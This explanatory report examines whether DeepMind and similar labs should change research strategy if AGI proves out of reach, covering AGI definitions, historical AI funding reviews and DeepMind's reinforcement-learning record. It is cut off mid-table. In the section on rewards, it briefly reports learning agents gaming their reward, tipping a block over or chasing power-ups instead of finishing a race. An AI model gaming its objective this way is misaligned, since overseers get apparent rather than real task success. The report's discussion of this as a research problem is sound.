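# Should DeepMind and similar AI laboratories change their research strategy when general intelligence looks out of reach?

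## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Definitions differ, and people in the field disagree about whether it already exists. DeepMind, a London laboratory co-founded by Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, has worked towards AGI from the start. OpenAI later made AGI part of its mission, and Meta and others adopted the same goal. Over the same years, critics have repeatedly argued that the methods then in use could not produce AGI, and that the laboratories should change methods, diversify their research or pursue a different goal.

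A laboratory faces this question as a planning problem when its newest model improves on the last one by less than its builders hoped, and respected researchers elsewhere say the method has a ceiling. The directors must still assign staff and computing power for the coming year, and chips in use for training one model are unavailable for training another.

Laboratories have to make such choices even in good years because computing power is scarce. OpenAI dropped its Sora video models in the spring of 2026 although they worked well. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Sora belonged to a different technical line from the GPT language models and that the company could not sustain both. OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems. Asked whether OpenAI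 might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman said "absolutely, yes", and added that a laboratory has to make a bet. Google DeepMind is under the same pressure. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that memory chips were in short supply and that a laboratory now has to balance running models for its users against training new ones.

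The premise that progress is limited was strongest around 2019 and again in 2024 and 2025. Results from 2026 have weakened it. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on an expert-level mathematics test.

### What the laboratories mean by AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, before the laboratories existed. Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Two definitions of the term matter most for this report.

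In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the brain as the standard because it is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible, so builders cannot be sure they have made a general system until it matches everything the brain can do. He also proposes a test in which a system is trained on nothing later than 1910 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Speaking to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he stressed the word "all", which includes founding a new genre of art, and he would add the physical skill of elite athletes.

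OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, this means the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing each step. The definition does not require originality or a body.

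A system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI but not Hassabis's. It might keep accounts, draft contracts, write software and run a supply chain unsupervised, and do so better than the people who now do these jobs. If such work makes up most of what an economy pays for, the system is AGI under the Charter. But if it has never had an idea that changed a field, and given the physics of 1910 would only produce competent papers in the style of 1910, and it cannot return a tennis serve, it is not AGI by Hassabis's definition. Conversely, a machine that equalled people at everything, including discovery and tennis, but never beat them would meet Hassabis's definition and fail the Charter's, which requires better than human work.

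At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Two weeks later, Legg was reported as saying that any such declaration was premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Their companies' different definitions do not fully explain the disagreement. Business Standard reported that Astra had scored 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows and 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks. Those scores do not clearly meet the standard in OpenAI's Charter, which is outperforming people at most paid work. Brockman did not rely on the Charter either. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras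 Tour*).

The definition of AGI also varies within a single company. In a post about AGI safety, Google (2025) described it as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", a much easier standard than all of them. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, tried to make the idea measurable. They list ten faculties, such as perception, memory, learning and social cognition. An evaluator would give a system private test tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report where the system falls among them. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of that sample in each faculty. This standard is far below the Einstein one, which came from the same laboratory.

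*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets an intermediate standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, with the storage of long-term memories an especially weak area. A claim that AGI is out of reach, or close, means little unless the speaker says which of these standards they are using.

### The methods in dispute

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward for good outcomes. According to Google DeepMind, its early program DQN learned 49 Atari games this way, given only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. The program learns to estimate how many points will follow from each possible move, picks moves with high estimates, and corrects the estimates as the real points come in. At Breakout, DeepMind's system was poor after 100 games, as good as any human after 300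 and superhuman after 500, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. It didn't need to be shown good moves, but it did need a score and a game it could freely replay hundreds of times, both of which are missing in much of life.

A large language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "moon" a tiny one. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be pieces of words.)

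Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of making such a model. Engineers run the network over a very large amount of text and, after each guess, adjust the parameters to make the word that came next more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. If the right word, "stove", had a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39; if further training raises that probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.69. Later stages adapt the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, often by reinforcement learning. Laboratories train their systems, freeze them and release them, as Hassabis put it in Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). A frozen model no longer learns, so if a user corrects it on Monday, it can repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless someone includes the correction in its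 input again. Researchers call the ability to keep learning after release continual learning, and these models lack it.

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power without changing the method much. For example, a laboratory might use last year's method to train a network with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. This would take about a hundred times as much computation, because computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and Fried reports that this was the company's largest run yet.

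A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a good world model could simulate pushing a cup, predict that it would fall off the table, and choose a gentler push. Google DeepMind describes Genie 3, its system for generating interactive environments, as a world model. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he thinks world models are essential for AGI because planning in the physical world depends on them.

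These five terms describe different aspects of AI development rather than rival methods. Pretraining is a stage, reinforcement learning is a way of training through feedback, and scaling means increasing quantities such as data and computing power. The leading laboratories pretrain language models, improve them by reinforcement learning and scale up both stages. A call to "change the method" can therefore mean anything from adding a training stage to starting again with a different kind of model.

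### Four doubts, four responses

People who say that the laboratories are on the wrong road may hold any of four quite different views.

"Out of reach" can mean that the method cannot reach AGI, however much money goes into it. This claim has a stronger and a weaker version. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, holds that large language models are a dead end, at least as Hassabis characterised the view to Kantrowitz. Hassabis rejects that view, but in January 2026 he too suspected that one or two big breakthroughs were still missing, such as continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning. For him the open issue is whether language models and similar systems will be the whole of a future AGI or only a key component. People who share a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it is within reach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's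 definition word for word but says bluntly that he expects no AGI this decade (Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). Hassabis estimated in January that AGI was five to ten years away, and in Mint's autumn profile his estimate was two to three years.

Another view is that the method would reach general intelligence, but too slowly or at too high a price. Hassabis has said that scaling still brings gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The evidence on Astra's costs is mixed. Live Science cites measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra cost about 75 per cent more per task than its predecessor on general tests, while its score on the firm's overall index was unchanged. On software engineering, however, it used about a third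 as many tokens, enough to offset a price per token two and a half times as high. These prices are what customers pay, so they are loose evidence of what the next advance will cost a laboratory.

Another complaint is that AGI is too vague to serve as a goal, and some of the people pursuing it agree. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch. That April, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had still kept it as the company's mission, without defining it. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that when Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced AGI's arrival, Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. This vagueness matters in practice because a laboratory that cannot say what would count as AGI will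 also struggle to tell whether its progress has stalled.

The last doubt is that AGI is the wrong goal even if it is clear and attainable, because narrower systems would do more good or less harm.

A laboratory can respond to any of this in four ways. It can persist with its current approach, as OpenAI did when it gave up Sora. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over the limits of text models was settled and that these models would go all the way to AGI. A laboratory can also diversify. Hassabis calls it an open empirical question whether scaling is enough, and he told the broadcaster Hannah Fry in *The future of intelligence* that Google DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation. Outsiders cannot easily check this split, and one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* had the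 impression that nearly all the money across the field goes to scaling. A third option is to change the method, for instance by building systems around world models and giving language a minor role. The fourth is to change the goal and build specialist systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

People often respond to doubts about a research method in ways that those doubts do not justify. If language models cannot reach AGI, that is a reason to look for another method, not to give up the goal. Doubt about a method may not even be a reason to switch. A laboratory that gives its current method a 20 per cent chance of success should keep it as its main bet if the best alternative has a 5 per cent chance and costs as much to pursue. And if Hassabis is right that language models are a necessary part of the answer, a laboratory that dropped them would need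 them again later.

The doubt about cost also depends on a comparison. A slow and expensive approach may still be the fastest available, and a laboratory might reasonably keep using it while chips get cheaper. A vague goal needs a different remedy, namely a definition and a way to measure progress, which Burnell and colleagues set out to supply. Switching to another kind of neural network would not make the goal clearer.

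Pursuing several routes to AGI does not answer the objection that AGI is the wrong goal. Technical success does not answer it either, and may make it more pressing. The case for specialist systems also does not depend on pessimism about general ones. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for scientific problems with a huge space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and enough data or a good simulator to learn from. Protein folding met those conditions, and it would have been worth solving however far off AGI was.

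Today's models may well be unable to keep learning after release, but this alone does not show that laboratories should build specialist tools. A critic would also have to show either that no other method is likely to provide continual learning at a tolerable cost, or that specialist tools are worth more than the general system would be.

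## How earlier AI programmes responded to doubt, 1966 to 2010

Funders and researchers had to make judgements like these about AI long before DeepMind existed, and enough time has passed to see how some of those judgements turned out.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation (mostly of Russian scientific papers) and closely related subjects. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the funding agencies. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) judged the work mainly as a way to save money or meet a practical need, because the agencies had funded it for those reasons.

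People reading raw machine translations of physics texts worked 21 per cent more slowly than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editing improved the machine output, but the US Air Force at the time paid $36 per thousand Russian words for the edited version, against $33 for contract translators, and waited an average of 109 days for a document. Human translators were not scarce. One government service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

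The technical outlook was poor too. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that translated simple, selected sentences into clean English. Ten years later, four systems translated an ordinary article about space biology into text that was harder to read than the 1954 samples, and one of them translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, wrote that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" because a machine would have to understand a text before it could translate it adequately. He still expected fully automatic translation some day, but the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful version.

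ALPAC wanted the government to fund computational linguistics as a science. Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres, because small-scale experiments had misled people before. He wrote this after others at the academy began to fear that officials would read the report on its own and cut linguistics as well. They had reason to worry because, as Hutchins (1996) points out, full-scale machine translation took up most of the money then going into language processing, so cutting translation would also cut most of the field's funding. Nelson (1967) counted only a small number of American institutions with translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*, the report effectively ended most research funding for a decade, and the subject revived in the 1980s with new approaches.

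The committee was right about the methods it reviewed. Good general translation came decades later, from programs that learn from huge collections of translated text instead of following hand-written rules like those of the 1960s.

### Lighthill's report on British AI

Britain held its own review a few years later. Brian Flowers headed the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, and asked James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he spent about two months on the survey. The field was new to him, but he was not entirely detached. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from the archives that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council gave him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes this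 steer as quite a strong one. The council also knew that senior AI researchers at Edinburgh were quarrelling, and Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, gives the quarrel as the reason for the review.

The council published the survey, with replies from four scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or inferring a molecule's structure from laboratory data. Category C was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both a bridge between the other two and "building robots", covered programs that imitated a human ability without doing useful work, including chess programs. He found respectable though disappointing progress in automation and brain modelling, and expected automation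 to do best by moving closer to industry and brain modelling by moving closer to biology. He thought the robot builders had failed to connect the two fields, and that their long-term goal, a general-purpose program, seemed "as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by search must choose among several options at each step, so the number of possible paths multiplies. With ten options at each step, there are a million paths after six steps and a trillion after twelve, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Programmers narrowed the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which paths to try, but Lighthill pointed out that people had to supply the rules. He concluded that AI programs worked when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject,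 and that programs meant to be general were disappointing.

AI researchers replied that Lighthill had left out their subject. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's three categories had no place for studying problem solving itself, separately from its applications and from how brains do it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether a brain or a computer is playing. McCarthy added that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually dealt with it using heuristics. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued along similar lines. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much work as Britain.

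Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Even McCarthy conceded that too many researchers got a computer to do something new without explaining how it worked, and that inventors of general schemes had missed their own deadlines for results.

Lighthill's critics had a good case that he undervalued basic research, but they did not resolve the problem of combinatorial explosion. They proposed better heuristics, but a general system would have to find these for itself in each new subject. Sutherland admitted that no solution to that problem was in sight.

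British AI shrank, and Howe describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted a decade. Williams (2024) records that the AI department at Edinburgh had only four academic staff by 1979. In 1982 Needham, reviewing the field again with a colleague, recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The government launched its Alvey programme for information technology the next year, and the department grew to 15 academic staff. It is hard to tell how much of the slump Lighthill caused, since the Edinburgh group was already breaking up. Lighthill maintained in a 1982 letter, which Agar quotes, that his report had greatly helped AI there to flourish.

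His forecasts are easier to judge, because he refused to look beyond the year 2000. He sided with those who thought nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn over a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. Scientists who had told him in letters to expect human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s were badly wrong. But machine reading of handwriting also seemed to him "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s banks had machines that read handwritten cheques.

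### Japan's Fifth Generation project

During its lean years, the Edinburgh department produced a version of the programming language Prolog that, by Howe's account, strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the project in 1982 and spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on it over ten years.

In Prolog, a logic programming language, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Ann is Carol's grandparent. The project's planners expected the computers of the 1990s to spend much of their time making such inferences from large stores of knowledge. So they set out to build machines designed for logic, with many processors making inferences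 at once.

The engineers built much of what they had planned. By 1992 they had working machines with hundreds of processors and an operating system written in a logic language, but there was little demand for them. Ordinary microprocessors sold so well that their makers could afford to improve them constantly, whereas a logic machine took years to design. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a special machine that starts five times as fast loses its lead in less than five years. Parallel hardware also did little to overcome the combinatorial explosion. With ten options at each step, a thousand processors can search at most three steps further than one processor in the same time.

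The planners were right that AI would come to depend on parallel machines. Today's AI chips do enormous numbers of calculations at once, but these are arithmetic for neural networks rather than steps in logic. The ministry had at least set a ten-year term, and it ended the main project on schedule, gave the software away and paid for only a short follow-up.

### Cyc

American companies, alarmed by the Japanese plan, set up a joint research company in Austin, Texas, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project there called Cyc. Lenat started from much the same observation as Lighthill, that programs work when people have put a lot of knowledge into them. Lighthill had taken this as a reason to specialise, but Lenat thought researchers should give a program all of common sense.

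The expert systems of the day, which gave advice in fields such as medicine, failed outside their specialism because they lacked knowledge that any child has, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once or that the dead stay dead. Lenat's staff wrote down such facts by hand in a formal logical language and grouped them into contexts, so that "vampires exist" could be true in a novel and false in a biology textbook.

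Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would hold enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. McCarthy had reported that most AI researchers also wanted to make more progress on representing knowledge before tackling how a machine could acquire it. But reading never replaced hand-coding. Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, which relied on government and commercial contracts, and he kept to the same basic method until he died in 2023. By then Cyc held tens of millions of statements. Estimates put the whole project at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

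Cyc was useful enough to attract paying customers, but it never showed the broad common sense that large language models later acquired from text. Cycorp published few results that outsiders could check. Lenat and his backers could always believe that a few million more facts would give Cyc common sense.

### The neglect and return of neural networks

The alternative to writing knowledge down was to have machines learn it from examples. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built simple neural networks that did this. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such networks could not do.

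The simplest kind of neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. No choice of weights and threshold will make it output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must exceed *t* for the network to output yes when only that weight's input is on. The threshold must be at least zero for it to output no when both inputs are off, because the total is then zero. The two weights added together therefore also exceed *t*, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

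McCarthy shared the general scepticism. In his review defending AI against Lighthill, he called it implausible that assemblies of model nerve cells would learn much without additional organisation. He had a point. The networks that eventually worked did need more structure. A middle layer of units removes the limit just described, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of calculating how a small change to each weight in every layer would alter the network's error. By the end of the decade Yann LeCun, then at Bell Laboratories, had a layered network that could read handwritten digits. Its successors read cheques in the 1990s.

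Interest then faded again. Rival methods such as support vector machines often did as well or better on the data sets of the day, and their mathematics was easier to analyse. Large networks were slow and difficult to train. Among the few who kept working on neural networks were Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. From 2004 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR paid for a modest programme led by Hinton.

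In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per picture, their network missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. They had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games.

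The network was recognisably a descendant of LeCun's from 1989. Better training techniques helped, but much of the difference came from data and computing power that nobody had in 1995. So the sceptics of the 1990s were mostly right about what neural networks could do then, but wrong to treat this as the limit of the method.

### Two opposite errors

Most funders and researchers abandoned neural networks, which later worked, while Cyc's backers persisted with a method that did not reach its goal. Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely, because a rule that would have kept neural networks going through the 1990s would probably have kept Cyc going too. In 2005 both had about twenty years of work behind them, a small group of believers, and critics who said the approach would never scale.

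An attentive funder might have noticed differences between neural networks and Cyc. Researchers could compare neural networks with rival methods on shared data sets, and a graduate student could try out a new idea with few resources. A network could also improve with more data and faster chips, while Cyc needed people to write its facts. These look like good reasons to have preferred neural networks, but they are much easier to see after 2012.

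The translation systems of the 1960s were a poor route to useful translation, and the agencies had good reason to stop funding them. But they did harm by also neglecting the problem of translation itself, even though the ALPAC committee had asked for continued research on language.

These cases don't show how often persistence succeeds, because historians and journalists pick cases with dramatic endings. Suppose a few researchers stick with each of a hundred unfashionable methods for twenty years, and two of the methods succeed. If the histories cover both successes and two of the failures, a reader who counts cases will put the success rate at 50 per cent when it was 2 per cent. The record also leaves out workable methods that everyone abandoned for good, because people discover that a method works only if somebody carries on with it or comes back to it later.

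McCarthy's review lists approaches that AI researchers had explored and tentatively rejected by 1974, including automaton models, random search and sequence extrapolation. Few people now tell the stories of those who worked on them. But large language models do something much like sequence extrapolation, which means predicting how a series continues. They do it with words, using methods that the researchers of 1974 would hardly have recognised.

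## DeepMind's reliance on reinforcement learning and the case against it, 2010 to 2019

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind two years before the ImageNet result, when few researchers would admit to working on general intelligence. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes how Hassabis, at a conference by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, hesitated mid-sentence before saying he meant to build AGI.

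The founders planned to build agents, programs that take actions and learn from the results, and wanted a single design that could learn many different tasks. The plan fitted Legg's earlier work with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, which defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that measure, a program that plays only chess has little intelligence, however well it plays. Reinforcement learning suited the plan because it assumes little about the task. The agent needs only something to observe, actions to choose from and a reward. Hassabis, whose doctorate was on memory and imagination in the brain, expected neuroscience to supply some of the missing ideas.

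The agents practised on games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives three reasons for using games from the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. They are varied enough to require general competence, they are hard enough to interest people, and outsiders designed them, so researchers could not have shaped the test to suit their own program. The games also provide a score and are easy to repeat many times, both of which reinforcement learning needs.

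### Learning Atari from the screen

The best precedent was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that became superhuman by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts were less successful, and many researchers concluded that the method only worked in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. They also found that reinforcement learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grew without limit instead of settling, and most of them moved to simpler functions with better guarantees of convergence. At DeepMind, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues returned to neural networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), using modern networks and hardware.

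The Q in the name of their deep Q-network, or DQN, stands for its estimate of the points to come from each action, assuming that the program plays as well as possible afterwards and counting later points for slightly less. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

*Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]*

In this equation *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *r* the points it earns at once, *s′* the situation that follows, *a′* an action available there, and *γ* a discount slightly below 1. The equation lets the program learn from single steps instead of waiting for the end of a game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network rates "move left" at 8.0. The program moves left and earns nothing, but the best action on the next screen is rated 10. With *γ* at 0.99, the target rating for "move left" is 0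 + 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, and training adjusts the network to shrink the square of the difference between 8.0 and 9.9. Over millions of corrections, the value of hitting a brick spreads back to the moves that made the hit possible.

DQN reduces each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and gives the network the last four, which together show the ball's direction. The network returns one Q for each joystick action. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it picks one at random, because otherwise it might never correct a Q that was too low. At the start every action is random, and the random share falls to 10 per cent over the first million frames.

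Much of the success came from experience replay, in which DQN stores its recent experience and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a program that currently prefers moving left will mostly see play on the left of the screen, so training only on new frames can leave it stuck in its current habits. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compare replay to how the brain's hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during sleep, and report that DQN played far worse without replay. For the 2015 version, DeepMind also calculated the targets (9.9 in the example) with an older copy of the network, so that they did not shift with every correction.

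In 2013 DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games, using the same network design and settings for each, and DQN beat the earlier methods on 43. To compare DQN with humans, DeepMind set random play at 0 per cent and the average score of a professional games tester at 100. It counted a score above 75 per cent as comparable to a human's, and DQN passed that mark on 29 games. In Frostbite, where random play earns about 65 points and the tester averaged 4,335, the mark was about 3,270 points. DeepMind used the same algorithm throughout but trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong.

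### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described is especially severe in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. One network learned to predict strong human players' moves from 30 million positions in their games, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The move predictions let AlphaGo ignore most legal moves. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, so AlphaGo could evaluate the position without searching to the end of the game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

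In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Later that year DeepMind generalised the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a system called AlphaZero.

AlphaZero uses a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 lines of play. It chooses moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program includes this estimate in the running average for every move along the line. As the search continues, the program explores good moves more and more often.

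After the game, the program trains the network to predict the winner and the share of the search's visits that each move received. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent and the search made 400 of its 800 visits to that move, the new target is 50 per cent. The next search starts from better guesses and so produces better targets. AlphaZero began with random play and repeated this over 44 million games of chess, which took nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

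In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Chess players complained that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match that DeepMind reported a year later. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero was far better at choosing which positions to examine.

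AlphaZero largely answered Lighthill's objection that people had to supply a program's rules of thumb, because it found its own in three different games. But its programmers still had to give it the exact rules of each game so that its search could work out what each move would lead to, and nobody can write such rules for a kitchen or a hospital ward.

### How much practice the agents needed

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked on reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory, pointed to the amount of play that Atari systems needed. Rainbow, a 2017 DeepMind system that combined several improvements to DQN, needed about 18 million frames before its median score over 57 Atari games matched a human's. That is 83 hours at 60 frames a second, for games that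 most people pick up within minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames, or about 324 hours, and the 2015 DQN had not reached the human level after 200 million.

Irpan conceded that this hardly matters where experience is easy to generate, as it is in games. It is a serious problem for robots, because an arm that tries one grasp every ten seconds takes nearly four months to make a million attempts. When he looked for practical uses of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with deep neural networks), the best he could find were two Google projects, one of which cut power use in data centres.

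*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared DQN with people in more detail, using the game Frostbite. The player hops between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo, avoids hazards, and must enter the finished igloo before time runs out. After about 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10 per cent of the level the professional tester reached after about two. Later variants reached 83 and 96 per cent, but one of them was only at 19 per cent after 116 hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average within 20 minutes of practice.

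Lake and colleagues also pointed out that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately play it with a different goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. DQN had learned which actions earn points, so it would have to be retrained for a new goal. They attributed the human advantage to causal models of the world, which people build quickly because even infants understand something about how objects and other people behave.

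A reviewer of their paper objected that the comparison was unfair because a person comes to Frostbite with years of experience with objects, goals and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like them should not either. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* makes the same criticism of learning from scratch, using a story about someone who learns a board game by losing thousands of times without ever asking how to win.

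In 2017, DeepMind researchers, including Hassabis and led by the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, published a reply to Lake and colleagues. They accepted the list of missing ingredients and agreed that models of the world were essential. But they wanted agents to learn those models with as little human design as possible, because people can't write ready-made models for most of the real world. The two groups disagreed about where prior knowledge should come from, and figures for hours of play can't settle that question.

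The figures soon improved. Two years after Irpan, Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, reports that an agent succeeded on all 57 Atari games in 2020. That agent, DeepMind's Agent57, used nearly 80 billion frames, about 42 years of continuous play, but by 2022 DeepMind had cut the requirement about 200-fold. In 2021 EfficientZero, which learned a model of each game and planned with it, passed the human median on a set of 26 games after two hours of play on each. Poor sample efficiency on Atari was therefore a fault of the algorithms of the time, not a fixed property of reinforcement learning. But EfficientZero learned each game separately and could not take up a new goal on request.

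### Rewards, luck and small changes

Irpan also raised problems that better sample efficiency would not solve. A reinforcement learner learns whatever behavior earns the reward as the programmer wrote it. In one experiment, researchers who wanted a robot arm to lift a red block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over. An OpenAI boat-racing program scored more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. Rewarding only complete success avoids such tricks, but the learner may then never succeed by chance and so have no success to learn from.

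Results also depended on luck. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random starting numbers, and three of the runs failed. A researcher whose program does no better than chance can't easily tell whether the idea is bad, the code has a bug or the run was unlucky. Each test therefore needs many repetitions, which multiplies an already large computing bill.

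Even a well-trained agent might have learned something narrower than it seemed. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), who worked at Vicarious, a company with a rival method, tested this in *Schema Networks* by changing the layout of Breakout after training. Their Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect about objects, such as that a ball that touches a brick destroys it and earns a point, and then plans backwards from the goal of scoring points. They compared it with A3C, a successor to DQN from DeepMind. One version of A3C received only the screen images, and another also received labels for the objects. Neither method had any practice on the changed games.

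| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
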